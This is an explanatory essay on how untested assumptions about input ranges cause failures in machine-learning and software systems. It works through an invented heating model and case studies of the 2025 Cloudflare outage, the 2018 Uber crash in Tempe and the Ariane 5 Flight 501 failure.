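# Untested assumptions about the inputs an AI system will receive

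## What an input-range assumption is

An input-range assumption is a belief that a system will not receive a certain kind of input, and the system's design relies on that belief. Designers may assume that a number never exceeds some limit, that a list never grows past some length, or that a certain object never appears in front of a camera. They need such assumptions because nobody can plan for everything that a sensor, a network or a person might send. Some designers write their assumptions down, but others make them without noticing, so the assumptions exist only as a storage size, a formula or a choice of data. In a well-known failure, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on Flight 501 in 1996 after guidance software reused from an older rocket had to handle a value too large for it to store.

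The problem is older than machine learning. According to slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018), all engineering involves assumptions about how a system and its environment will behave. The slides trace accidents to assumptions that were wrong from the start or became wrong later. Machine learning makes the problem harder because nobody writes out a learned system's behaviour case by case.

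### A small model and some vocabulary

Take an invented example. A firm wants to predict how much heat a building needs from the outdoor temperature. In conventional programming somebody writes the rule that links the two. In machine learning a program works the rule out from examples, which go by the name of training data. Here the training data are a few hundred past hours, each with a temperature T and the heat that the building drew, and every temperature lies between 5 and 40 °C. The program looks for the straight line that runs closest to the examples and arrives at

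demand = 50 − 1.2T kilowatts.

That formula is the model. At 20 °C it gives 50 − 24 = 26 kW.

A neural network is a model with many adjustable numbers, often millions or billions. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and the last layer produces another list of numbers. Training adjusts the multipliers until the outputs fit the examples. In a classifier, the outputs are scores for a fixed list of labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

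A distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. For the building, 12 °C would be common and 39 °C rare. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) gives the standard account: the training data are samples from a distribution P(X,Y) of inputs X and correct outputs Y, and the model approximates P(Y|X), the outputs to expect for a given input. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the inputs the training data were drawn from.

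### Three sets and two claims

Three sets of inputs matter, and they are easy to run together.

- The assumed range, A, is the set of inputs that the designers expected and designed for. For the heating model it is 5 to 40 °C.
- The operating inputs, O, are the inputs that in fact arrive once the system is in use.
- The model scope, S, is the set of inputs on which the system behaves acceptably, whether or not anyone expected them.

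Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of model scope in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, defining it as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the true answer. When the model predicts a quantity, exact equality is too strict, so the definition needs a tolerance. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore refer to inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate. They also point out that the scope is theoretical, because drawing its boundary would require the true answer for every possible input.

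A safe system needs O to lie within S. Designers usually get there by way of A, with two separate claims:

1. A lies within S. The design is right for what it expects.
2. O lies within A. The expectation is true.

If both claims hold, the system will handle every input it receives acceptably. Engineers can investigate the first claim by feeding the system inputs from A. The second claim is about the world, so studying the system alone can't settle it. Engineers usually test a learned model on examples held back from training, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) observes that these almost always come at random from the same pool as the training examples. A good score on them is therefore evidence for the first claim but almost no evidence for the second.

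The first claim can fail even on expected inputs. One network that Guérin and colleagues used mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 pictures in its own training data, about a quarter of one per cent. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that never learned one traffic sign, because its builders had chosen the training settings that gave the highest overall score. The sign was an expected input, but the overall score hid the model's failure to learn it.

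Training data can also differ from A. Dario and colleagues worked on a system that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They had a written operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions under which a system is designed to work. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training pictures (64%) fell within the ODD's limits on position and attitude. When nobody has written an ODD, as with the heating model, the range of the training data tends to become A by default.

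An unanticipated input is one that arrives despite lying outside A. It does harm only if it also lies outside S. At 2 °C, the heating model gives 47.6 kW, and if the building needs about 48 kW, the broken assumption does no harm. At 45 °C, the model gives −4 kW, which no building can draw, so that input lies outside S as well. Even then, it may do no harm, because a boiler controller that treats negative figures as zero would correct the error. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* makes the related point that detecting an unfamiliar input is little help in predicting how the model will behave on it.

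Real networks show the same thing, but with a less sharp boundary. Guérin and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and brightened the test pictures step by step. The network labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. At factor 2, an assumption of ordinary lighting would have been false, but the network still labelled about four in five pictures correctly. No single brightness level marks where S ends. The boundary also depends on the model, so retraining can move it, and evidence for the first claim does not automatically apply to the new version.

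### Six kinds of assumption

The table groups input-range assumptions by the property of the input they concern. The logarithm and click-count examples come from Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, a digest of experience at Google and Microsoft, and the frog example comes from Guérin and colleagues. The other examples are invented.

| Kind | The belief | An input that breaks it |
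|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The value stays within limits | A negative number reaches code that takes its logarithm |
| Size or count | No more than so many items arrive | An eleventh passenger on a booking form with room for ten |
| Category | Everything is of a listed kind | A frog in front of a cat-or-dog classifier |
| Combination | Values that are ordinary alone are ordinary together | 35 °C and heavy snowfall in one weather report |
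| Rate or timing | Inputs arrive at the expected pace and age | A count of clicks so far, read after an hour in training and after a minute in use |
| Source | Inputs come from the expected sender or instrument | Readings from a thermometer that someone has moved from the roof to the boiler room |

One input can break several of these assumptions at once. The assumptions differ in how much an observer has to see to notice the break. An observer can notice an unexpected magnitude from a single value, but has to see both values to notice an odd pair, since each value is normal on its own. Noticing a break in timing may require a clock or a record of earlier inputs. A break in source may be impossible to detect from the value, because 22 °C from the boiler room is the same number as 22 °C from the roof.

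An input that breaks a category assumption always lies outside S, however good the model is. For example, a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" has no right label for a frog, though it may still label a brightened picture of a cat correctly.

### What happens when the sensor breaks

Now the outdoor sensor of the invented heating system fails. Its maker chose −999 as the error code, and that number reaches the model as a temperature:

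50 − 1.2 × (−999) = 50 + 1,198.8 = 1,248.8 kW.

The highest figure the model gives anywhere in its assumed range is 44 kW, at 5 °C. This prediction is about 28 times that, which is too large to be believable, but the program reports no error and outputs it in the same format as any other prediction.

Conventional code may stop on such a value. If a programmer had typed in a table with one row per degree from 5 to 40, the program would find no row for −999 and halt. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the usual safeguards: a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects some inputs of the wrong type, and other faults trigger warnings or exceptions while the program runs. The paper adds that, in the worst case, ordinary software also misbehaves without alerting anyone. For example, a program with the heating formula typed in by hand would have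 returned the same 1,248.8 kW.

Conventional programs and fitted models therefore differ in degree. A conventional program contains many separately written cases, and it can stop where none applies. A fitted formula gives an answer for any number. A neural network likewise gives an answer for any list of numbers of the right length, and only an input of the wrong shape stops the calculation. *Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (2023) attributes this to the complex optimisation that produces such classifiers, which builds in no clear failure mode for unknown inputs to trigger. A confident score does not guarantee that a prediction is well founded. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) warns that a picture can look valid and yield a numerically confident output even though the internal features on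 which the prediction should rest are missing.

An error code of −999 is easy to notice. But if the maker had chosen −1, the heating model would have returned 51.2 kW, a plausible figure for a frosty day. Colyer retells the story of a similar outage at Google. A request for data began to fail in some cases and returned −1, which was a legal value for that field, so everything looked normal. The system retrained daily on the previous day's traffic, so the −1s became training data and the model learned to treat them as normal inputs. After that, a comparison with recent training data would not have flagged −1 as unusual.

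It is hard to establish how often AI systems fail silently. *Failing Loudly* assumes that they tend to, but does not measure it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent. These include two of the four incidents involving model drift but none of the four infrastructure failures, which tend to set off standard error-rate alerts. The figures are consistent with the assumption, but the counts are very small and the collection includes only incidents where someone had documented harm, so they can't be used to estimate a general rate.

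### Three ways an assumption breaks

Sometimes the cause is an accident. The world is as the designers expected, but a fault corrupts the data before it reaches the model, as with the broken sensor. The symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives another example, in which a software update starts to send amounts of money in cents where the model expects euros. A purchase of €40 then arrives as 4,000. If some customers do spend €4,000, the number falls within every limit on size but still violates the assumption that amounts are in euros. Once someone repairs the fault, the inputs return to normal and the model needs no change.

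In other cases the world itself changes. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) states that what a model has learned stays valid only as long as the regularities in its training data hold. Statisticians distinguish three forms of change, which *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* defines.

- In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A harsh winter brings −8 °C, and the building responds to temperature as it always did.
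- In a label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common, while patients who have it show the same symptoms as before.
- In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. The owners insulate the building, and a 10 °C morning that used to call for 38 kW now calls for 30.

Concept shift leaves the second claim intact. Every temperature still lies between 5 and 40 °C, so O is still within A, but S has shrunk, and the first claim has become false since the engineers tested it. Monitoring the temperatures alone would not reveal this. Inputs can also change without harm. Rabanser and colleagues remark that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of the shifts are benign, as one would expect when the new inputs fall inside S.

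Accidents and changes in the environment need different repairs. A worn sensor needs to be replaced, while a new environment means the system needs retraining on new data. Retraining on a worn sensor's output would repeat the mistake behind the Google outage.

The third cause is an adversary who looks for inputs that the design does not handle and sends them on purpose. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers, where an attacker can make the network mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Guérin and colleagues list such pictures among out-of-distribution inputs, whereas Dario and colleagues cite them as a known source of errors inside the training distribution. Which description fits depends largely on how the designers described A. If A is "pictures of runways in daylight", the altered picture is an expected input and the first claim has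 failed. If A is "pictures exactly as the camera took them", the altered picture falls outside A and the second claim has failed.

Past frequency helps predict accidental inputs. If a million independent readings contain no error codes, a standard statistical bound puts the rate of error codes below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that future readings will come from the same process as past ones. That assumption is less reliable when the world changes, and it fails when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the chance of a given input then depends on whether someone can find it and gains by sending it. The million readings without an error code would then show only that nobody has yet had both the ability and a reason to send one.

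The method of Rabanser and colleagues detects a shift by comparing compressed summaries of old and new data. Because many different inputs share the same summary, the researchers concede that it is easy to construct a shift that changes the inputs but not the summaries. They speculate that such shifts are exceedingly unlikely when nobody is trying to cause one, and they do not offer the method as a defence against an attacker.

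## How an assumption goes untested

Programmers set most limits for ordinary reasons. Memory costs money, and a program runs faster if it reserves its memory in advance, so a programmer has to decide the maximum number of items the program will hold. Suppose the firm with the invented heating model also writes a program that collects the readings from every thermometer in a building. Its largest customer has 30 thermometers, and the programmer reserves space for 100 readings. The limit then goes untested in the following way.

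1. The programmer sets the limit to save memory or time.
2. Colleagues compare it with present use and judge it safe, because it is more than three times the largest number that anyone has needed.
3. Testers choose inputs that they think could occur. They try no thermometers, one, 30 and perhaps 50. Nobody tries 101, for the same reason that the programmer stopped at 100, and every test passes.
4. Something changes upstream, meaning in a part of the system that supplies the program with data. The maker of the thermometers updates them, and each one now sends temperature, humidity, battery level and signal strength as four separate readings. The building sends 30 × 4 = 120.
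5. The program meets its limit for the first time while it is heating somebody's building, and it runs code that nobody has ever seen run.

The people who judged the margin safe in step 2 were thinking only of gradual growth. If the customer added a thermometer every month, the 70 spare places would last almost six years. The update used them up in a day because it multiplied the count instead of adding to it.

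The tests in step 3 check only the first claim, that the design is right for the expected inputs, because the testers picked the inputs themselves. Test data copied from real use would not have helped much, because real use had never come near the limit either. A test with 101 readings would have taken a few minutes and shown what the program does beyond its limit, but not whether the program would ever receive that many. The thermometer maker's tests also passed. They checked that the humidity figure was right, and the maker had no way of knowing that a customer's program stopped at 100.

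### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network of servers that stand between websites and their visitors, where they speed up delivery and block attacks. On 18 November 2025, those servers began to return error pages instead of the sites people had requested. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, a report published the same day, the company's chief executive called it Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 and traced it to a file that feeds a machine-learning model (Prince, 2025).

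The model is part of Cloudflare's Bot Management product. It scores each request by how likely it is to have come from a program rather than a person, and website owners use the scores to decide which requests to let in. A configuration file lists the features, which are the individual traits of a request that the model considers. Because people who run bots keep changing their methods, Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

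To run faster, the servers reserved memory for the features in advance, and they accepted at most 200. The model used about 60, and Prince still described the limit as well above current use when he explained the crash.

The file came from a database query that rested on a second assumption. Cloudflare used ClickHouse, database software that splits a large table across several machines. The pieces were stored in a database called r0, and users could search them all at once through a combined table in another database, called default. Each column therefore existed in both databases under the same table name. The query requested the columns of the table "http_requests_features" without specifying the database. That omission had made no difference, because users who requested such a list saw only the columns in default.

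At 11:05 UTC Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions so that users could also see the tables in r0. They did this because users already had implicit access to those tables, and making it explicit would allow finer control over who could run what. The change worked as intended, and the query now returned columns from both databases. For a table with columns a and b, the list would now read a, a, b, b. The program that built the feature file turned the repeated rows into repeated features.

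The published numbers do not quite fit together. Prince wrote that the file doubled in size, but also that the model used about 60 features and the bad file held more than 200. Doubling 60 gives 120, which the servers would have accepted. He also wrote that the extra permissions more than doubled the rows in the query's response, but he did not give the exact count or explain the difference. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company that Cisco owns, also reports growth from about 60 to more than 200 without explaining it. Prince's account does make clear that the file went over the limit.

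When the number of features exceeded the limit, the servers' code detected this and produced an error, as it should. But the next instruction was a call to "unwrap", a function in the programming language Rust that returns a result if there is one and stops the program if there is an error. Nobody had written anything else for the program to do when the check failed. Prince did not describe the tests that this code had passed, but it is unlikely that any of them included 201 features, since that would have caused the same crash.

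The crash was easy to notice but hard to explain, because the errors came and went, which internal faults seldom do. ClickHouse runs on a cluster of machines, and the engineers were updating the permissions gradually, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the cluster had answered the query. ThousandEyes saw the same test of the same website succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, especially after the company's status page, hosted on another company's servers, happened to fail at the same time. By Prince's timeline the first errors reached customers at 11:28 (his text has 11:20), and an automated test caught them at 11:31. The engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24, almost three hours later. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

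### Errors in one version, zeros in the other

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy (FL) to a new one (FL2). The proxy is the program that handles each request. Both versions received the oversized file. Customers on FL2 got error pages. On FL, bot scoring failed without showing customers an error, and every request received a score of zero.

*Bot score*, a page of Cloudflare's product documentation, lists scores from 1, almost certainly a bot, to 99, almost certainly a person. Scores from 2 to 29 count as likely automated, and 0 means that the system has not computed a score. A website owner who wants to keep bots out might reasonably block every score below 30, but that rule would also block everyone whose request had no computed score. Prince confirmed that customers with rules against bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, or people mistaken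 for bots. Customers who did not use the scores in their rules noticed nothing.

Like the −1 in the Google outage, the zero is a code for "no answer" that the next program treats as an answer. The customer's rule also makes an input-range assumption, that every score is a real score. The rule's author probably never tested it, because in normal operation most requests do get a real score.

The engineers' decisions suggest that the loud failure was the worse one for some services. At 13:05, before they had found the cause, they moved two internal services back to a prior version of the proxy because the damage there was smaller. A missing score did little harm to a service that didn't use scores, while a crash stopped everything. But for a shop that blocked bots, the old proxy turned away real customers, and its output didn't show that anything was wrong.

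On 5 December 2025 Cloudflare had another outage, which affected customers with about 28% of its web traffic for some 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers had used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. They had used it several times before, but never on a rule whose action was "execute", which tells the proxy to run a further set of rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read the results of the rules it had not run. The bug had been in the code for many years. This time the old proxy returned errors and the new one kept working, so the old version was not generally more tolerant of faults.

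Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary from outside the company, emphasizes the words "never before" in Cloudflare's account, though its author thinks operators should have as many killswitches as possible. The killswitch had worked well, but only on other kinds of rule. Those successes were little evidence that it would work in the untried case, just as a test with 30 thermometers is little evidence of what will happen with 101.

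### Why nobody checked the file

A program that accepts data from strangers normally checks it, because strangers make mistakes and some of them mean harm. Cloudflare's servers gave less scrutiny to the feature file, which came from another of the company's own programs. The first remedy on Prince's list was to harden the handling of internally generated configuration files "in the same way we would for user-generated input". A program that did this would treat a file with 201 features as it treats a malformed request from an unknown visitor, as something that will happen sooner or later and must not bring the server down. (One way to write such checks is a schema, a machine-readable list of what the data must contain.)

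Cloudflare showed the same trust in how it distributed files. In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month after the outage, the company admitted that it released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of its customers, but sent configuration changes to the whole network at once. Its distribution system could bring a change to 90% of the servers within seconds. The assumption about 200 features therefore had its first real test on the whole network at the same time. In a staged release, the same file would have crashed a few servers, and the engineers would have learned about the limit from those crashes.

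The company had finished the work by May 2026. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) attributed both outages to "code that assumed inputs would always be valid" and described new coding rules, enforced by automated reviewers. One forbids "unwrap" outside tests and build scripts. Another requires each service to verify that the systems it depends on are in an expected state before it processes anything. Cloudflare argued that under these rules, reviewers would have rejected the faulty code in both cases before it ran.

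This is easy to believe of the first rule, because it names the function that crashed the servers. But the company wrote the rule after it knew which function had failed, so the match shouldn't count for much. The rule is still a real gain because it makes the program cope with oversized files, though it doesn't make them rarer. The second rule is broader and takes more work to follow, because somebody has to write down the expected state. Whoever wrote the query would have had to notice that it depended on "columns from one database only" before they could write that down.

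### The Tempe crash of March 2018

An assumption about categories is harder to check than one about a count, because it has no number that people can compare with present use. One such assumption played a part in the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck a 49-year-old woman as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane-wide approach to a junction, where there was no crossing. The car was a Volvo under the control of an experimental driving system that Uber had developed and fitted. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

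The driving system tracked nearby objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For instance, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crossing.

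The software could still detect a person away from a crossing. If it kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough, it could work out from her movement that she was walking across the road. But whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and began again from a single position, which can't show movement. Two positions a second apart would be enough to show that somebody was crossing at, say, 1.4 metres per second.

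The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of the woman from the car's own records:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Stationary and along the left lane, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
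| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its way |

Each time the system gave her a new label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it usually treated her as a stationary object beside the car's path. When a label lasted, the system used the goal attached to that label and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. It never labeled her a "pedestrian", the only label that could have led to a correct prediction.

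The Board's two documents explain that last fact differently. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, attributes it to her being away from a crossing and adds that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report treats the missing goal and the wrong labels as separate limitations, and says that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. The final report's explanation better fits the description of how the software worked, in which distance from a crossing affected the goal but not the label.

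The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the woman without braking harder than its design allowed. It also waited one second before braking, because Uber was concerned that false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the human operator in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

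The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Among the contributing causes, it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures to keep them from growing complacent. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing where she did while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from known kinds of software limitation, including the failure to classify the woman and predict her path. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The missing goal was therefore one cause among several, and the crash should not be attributed to a single bad assumption.

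People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross away from crossings. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers, "routinely" in one part of the final report and "occasionally" in another, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Uber had also specified in writing that the system could operate on mapped urban and rural roads, at up to 45 mph, in most weather and at any hour. The car was within those limits that night. Under the written conditions, a person crossing an urban road was an expected input, and the design failed on it, because the software's goals were set as if that input would not occur. The crash shows that nobody had adequately reconciled these two descriptions of the assumed range.

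Those 50,000 drives may have concealed the problem. When an operator brakes for a jaywalker, the encounter ends safely and nobody learns what the software would have done. The NTSB did not report how often that happened on this route. Its factual report lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, but no car struck a pedestrian in any of them. Because an operator was ready to step in, this record is weak evidence about the software alone. There are also statistical limits on what any number of safe drives can prove.

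### A trusted file and an incomplete list

Both failures followed a great deal of normal operation. Cloudflare generated a new feature file every five minutes, or 288 a day, but Prince described the file as previously fixed in size, so each one tested the limit only at the same safe size. Uber's cars, by contrast, had been meeting the difficult input for some time. Cloudflare's engineers could have exposed their assumption with one artificially large file, without knowing anything about permissions or databases. Uber's engineers had to notice that something was missing from a list, which they could have learned from their operators' experience.

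The beliefs also went unquestioned for different reasons. Cloudflare trusted the file's contents because the file came from inside the company. Uber had no such reason to trust its inputs, since anyone can walk into a road. Its assumption went untested because the list of goals looked complete. Every object got a label, and most labels led to a prediction, even when the prediction was wrong.

That made the Tempe failure hard to notice until the last moments. The driving system reported no sensor or system fault during the trip, and for more than four seconds it produced predictions in the usual form, none of which put the woman in the car's path. Anyone who opened an affected website could see that Cloudflare's new proxy had failed, although the engineers still needed hours to find the cause. The old proxy failed more like the car did, because it produced zeros instead of an error.

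After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, and so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. The company then replayed the sensor data from Tempe through a version from September 2018. It told the NTSB that the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and would have begun to brake more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a case its engineers already knew, and the new version included other changes, so the result can't show how much each repair contributed. The new goal fills one gap in the list. Keeping the earlier positions should help more widely, because the software can then use the movement of an object that it has labelled wrongly or has no label for.

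## How reused components carry old assumptions with them

Cloudflare's and Uber's engineers wrote their code for the same systems in which it later failed. Many other components come from an older product, a supplier or a public download. Reuse saves money, and it can make a system safer, because years of use give people time to find a component's faults. But a component's record also depends on its old surroundings, and people tend to attribute that record to the component alone.

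Suppose the invented heating model has run in its building for five years, making 43,800 hourly predictions, and nobody has complained. The firm then installs the same model in an identical building in a colder town, where winter nights reach −15 °C. Its salespeople can truthfully mention the 43,800 good predictions, but none was for a temperature below 5 °C, so they are no evidence of how well the model will predict on those colder nights.

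The formula and the building are the same, so the move leaves the model scope S unchanged, but it changes the operating inputs O. The five good years are evidence about how the model will do in the new town only to the extent that its temperatures overlap with the old ones, and judging the overlap requires knowing the old inputs. A team that counts complaints may have no reason to keep that information. The new owner may also be reluctant to retest the model, since avoiding that work was one reason to reuse it.

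### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, or about 30 seconds after lift-off, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The heads of the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed the independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, which published its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), six weeks after the accident.

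Ariane 5 relied on an inertial reference system, which measures which way the rocket points and how it moves. The system's computer calculated angles and velocities and sent them to the main on-board computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. Their design, especially the software, was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

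Part of that software, the alignment function, was useful only on the ground. Before launch, it used gravity to find which way was down and the Earth's rotation to find which way was north. The calculation assumed that the rocket was standing still at a known place. After lift-off, the rocket's real movements registered as sensor errors, so the results were meaningless. The function still kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight.

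The reason dated back more than ten years, to earlier Ariane rockets, whose controllers might have to halt the countdown in its last few seconds. A fresh alignment took 45 minutes or more, which could make them miss a short launch window. The designers therefore left the function running until 50 seconds after the unit had switched to flight mode, to give the ground equipment time to take back control. Controllers used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The Board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

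Leaving working code unchanged is reasonable, because any change can introduce a new fault and the changed version has no flight record. But the reused code had flown only on Ariane 4's trajectory.

### Seven variables, four protected

The alignment function calculated a number called horizontal bias, or BH, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program held BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can represent enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A value outside that range raised an exception, a signal that the program can't continue normally.

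The designers had foreseen this kind of error. Extra code can catch an oversized value before the conversion, but it takes computing time, and they had set a maximum workload target of 80% for the unit's computer. They therefore examined every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each of the three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

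Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this assumption, so it received more scrutiny than Cloudflare's limit of 200 features appears to have had. But the Board found no direct reference to the justification in the source code, and it concluded that the volume of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. It also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

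The belief was true on Ariane 4 anyway, because that rocket's path kept BH below the limit, with an adequate margin, for as long as the function ran. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and followed a different path, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

The Board's public report gives no values for BH, but a rough calculation shows how a comfortable margin can disappear. Suppose that BH is proportional to horizontal velocity, and that this velocity rises steadily, five times as fast on Ariane 5 as on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 reached the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off, so Ariane 4 would have needed about 150 seconds. The function stopped after 40 seconds, when Ariane 4's value would have been about 27% of the limit. An engineer who knew only Ariane 4 could fairly have called that a large margin, but a rocket five times as fast would still have exceeded the limit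 before the function stopped. Real velocities do not rise so evenly, so the 27% is only an illustration.

### Two identical units

The specification required each unit to report the failure, store the details and shut down its processor after any exception. The Board traced this rule to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. If a part breaks in one unit, that unit should stop and let the other take over. If each unit independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking during a flight, both would fail in about one flight in a million. That calculation does not apply to a design fault, because both units contain the fault and operate under the same flight conditions.

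At 36.7 seconds, BH exceeded the limit in the standby unit, which shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data, much as Google's model treated −1 as a real value. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart at about 39 seconds, and the self-destruct system worked as designed.

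The Board held that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and that the overflow alone did not cause the mission to fail. The units could have kept sending their best estimates. The rocket would probably have lost nothing it needed, because the alignment result had no use in flight. According to the computer scientist Gérard Le Lann, the failure cost about 1.9 billion French francs, or $370 million, and caused a year's delay.

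### How the tests missed it

Engineers tested the inertial unit against heat, vibration and other environmental conditions at levels beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but they never tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. A full flight is hard to reproduce on the ground, but they could have fed the unit simulated accelerometer signals while rotating it on a turntable. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the failure.

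Nobody ran the test, largely because the unit's specification did not require it. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of the requirements, so the testers were working from a specification that did not describe the flight. The Board did not explain why the partners made this decision.

A second opportunity came in the system tests, where engineers simulated complete flights many times. These simulations did include the Ariane 5 trajectory. The original plan was to connect the real inertial units and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 the project decided to replace them with software written to imitate them. Its reasons were these:

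- The units should count as fully qualified by their own tests.
- The electronics that made the artificial signals were not precise enough to test navigation.
- Engineers can simulate a broken unit only with a model, because real equipment does not break on request.
- The real unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which complicated the connection.

The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project had drawn the wrong conclusion. A system test should show whether the whole system works in its particular application, so it is better to give up some precision than to leave out a critical unit. The substitute software could reproduce the limit on BH only if somebody had known about it and put it in.

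Each level of testing therefore relied on the other. The unit's own tests left out the trajectory. The system tests left out the unit, partly because it had passed its own tests, so the unit was first exposed to the trajectory in flight. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the actual trajectory of Flight 501, and it failed in the same way.

In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA announced that it would switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down after a fault, and test the unit's electronics with real trajectories. Switching off the function removes this particular overflow, and testing with real trajectories could expose undiscovered limits. The Board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limitations, which might have prompted someone to compare those limitations with the new rocket's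 path.

### Le Lann's dissent

The Board attributed the failure to specification and design errors in the software. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Le Lann, of the French computer-science institute INRIA, used the Board's own account of events to argue that the real faults lay in system engineering, the work of turning a whole mission's needs into exact specifications for its parts.

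Le Lann mainly argues that somebody responsible for the whole rocket should have worked out the range of BH and how much space was needed to store its converted value. A programmer decides how large a purely internal variable, such as a loop counter, may grow, but BH depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, so its range followed from physics and the mission. In his view, the conversion procedure was correct, as many Ariane 4 flights had shown, but the space for storing its result was too small.

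Le Lann supported this with a thought experiment. If engineers had built the same conversion into a chip, with the same 16 bits for the result, Flight 501 would have failed in the same way. By the Board's logic, the cause would then have been a hardware design error. Le Lann thought both labels were equally meaningless, because the mistake was the same in either case.

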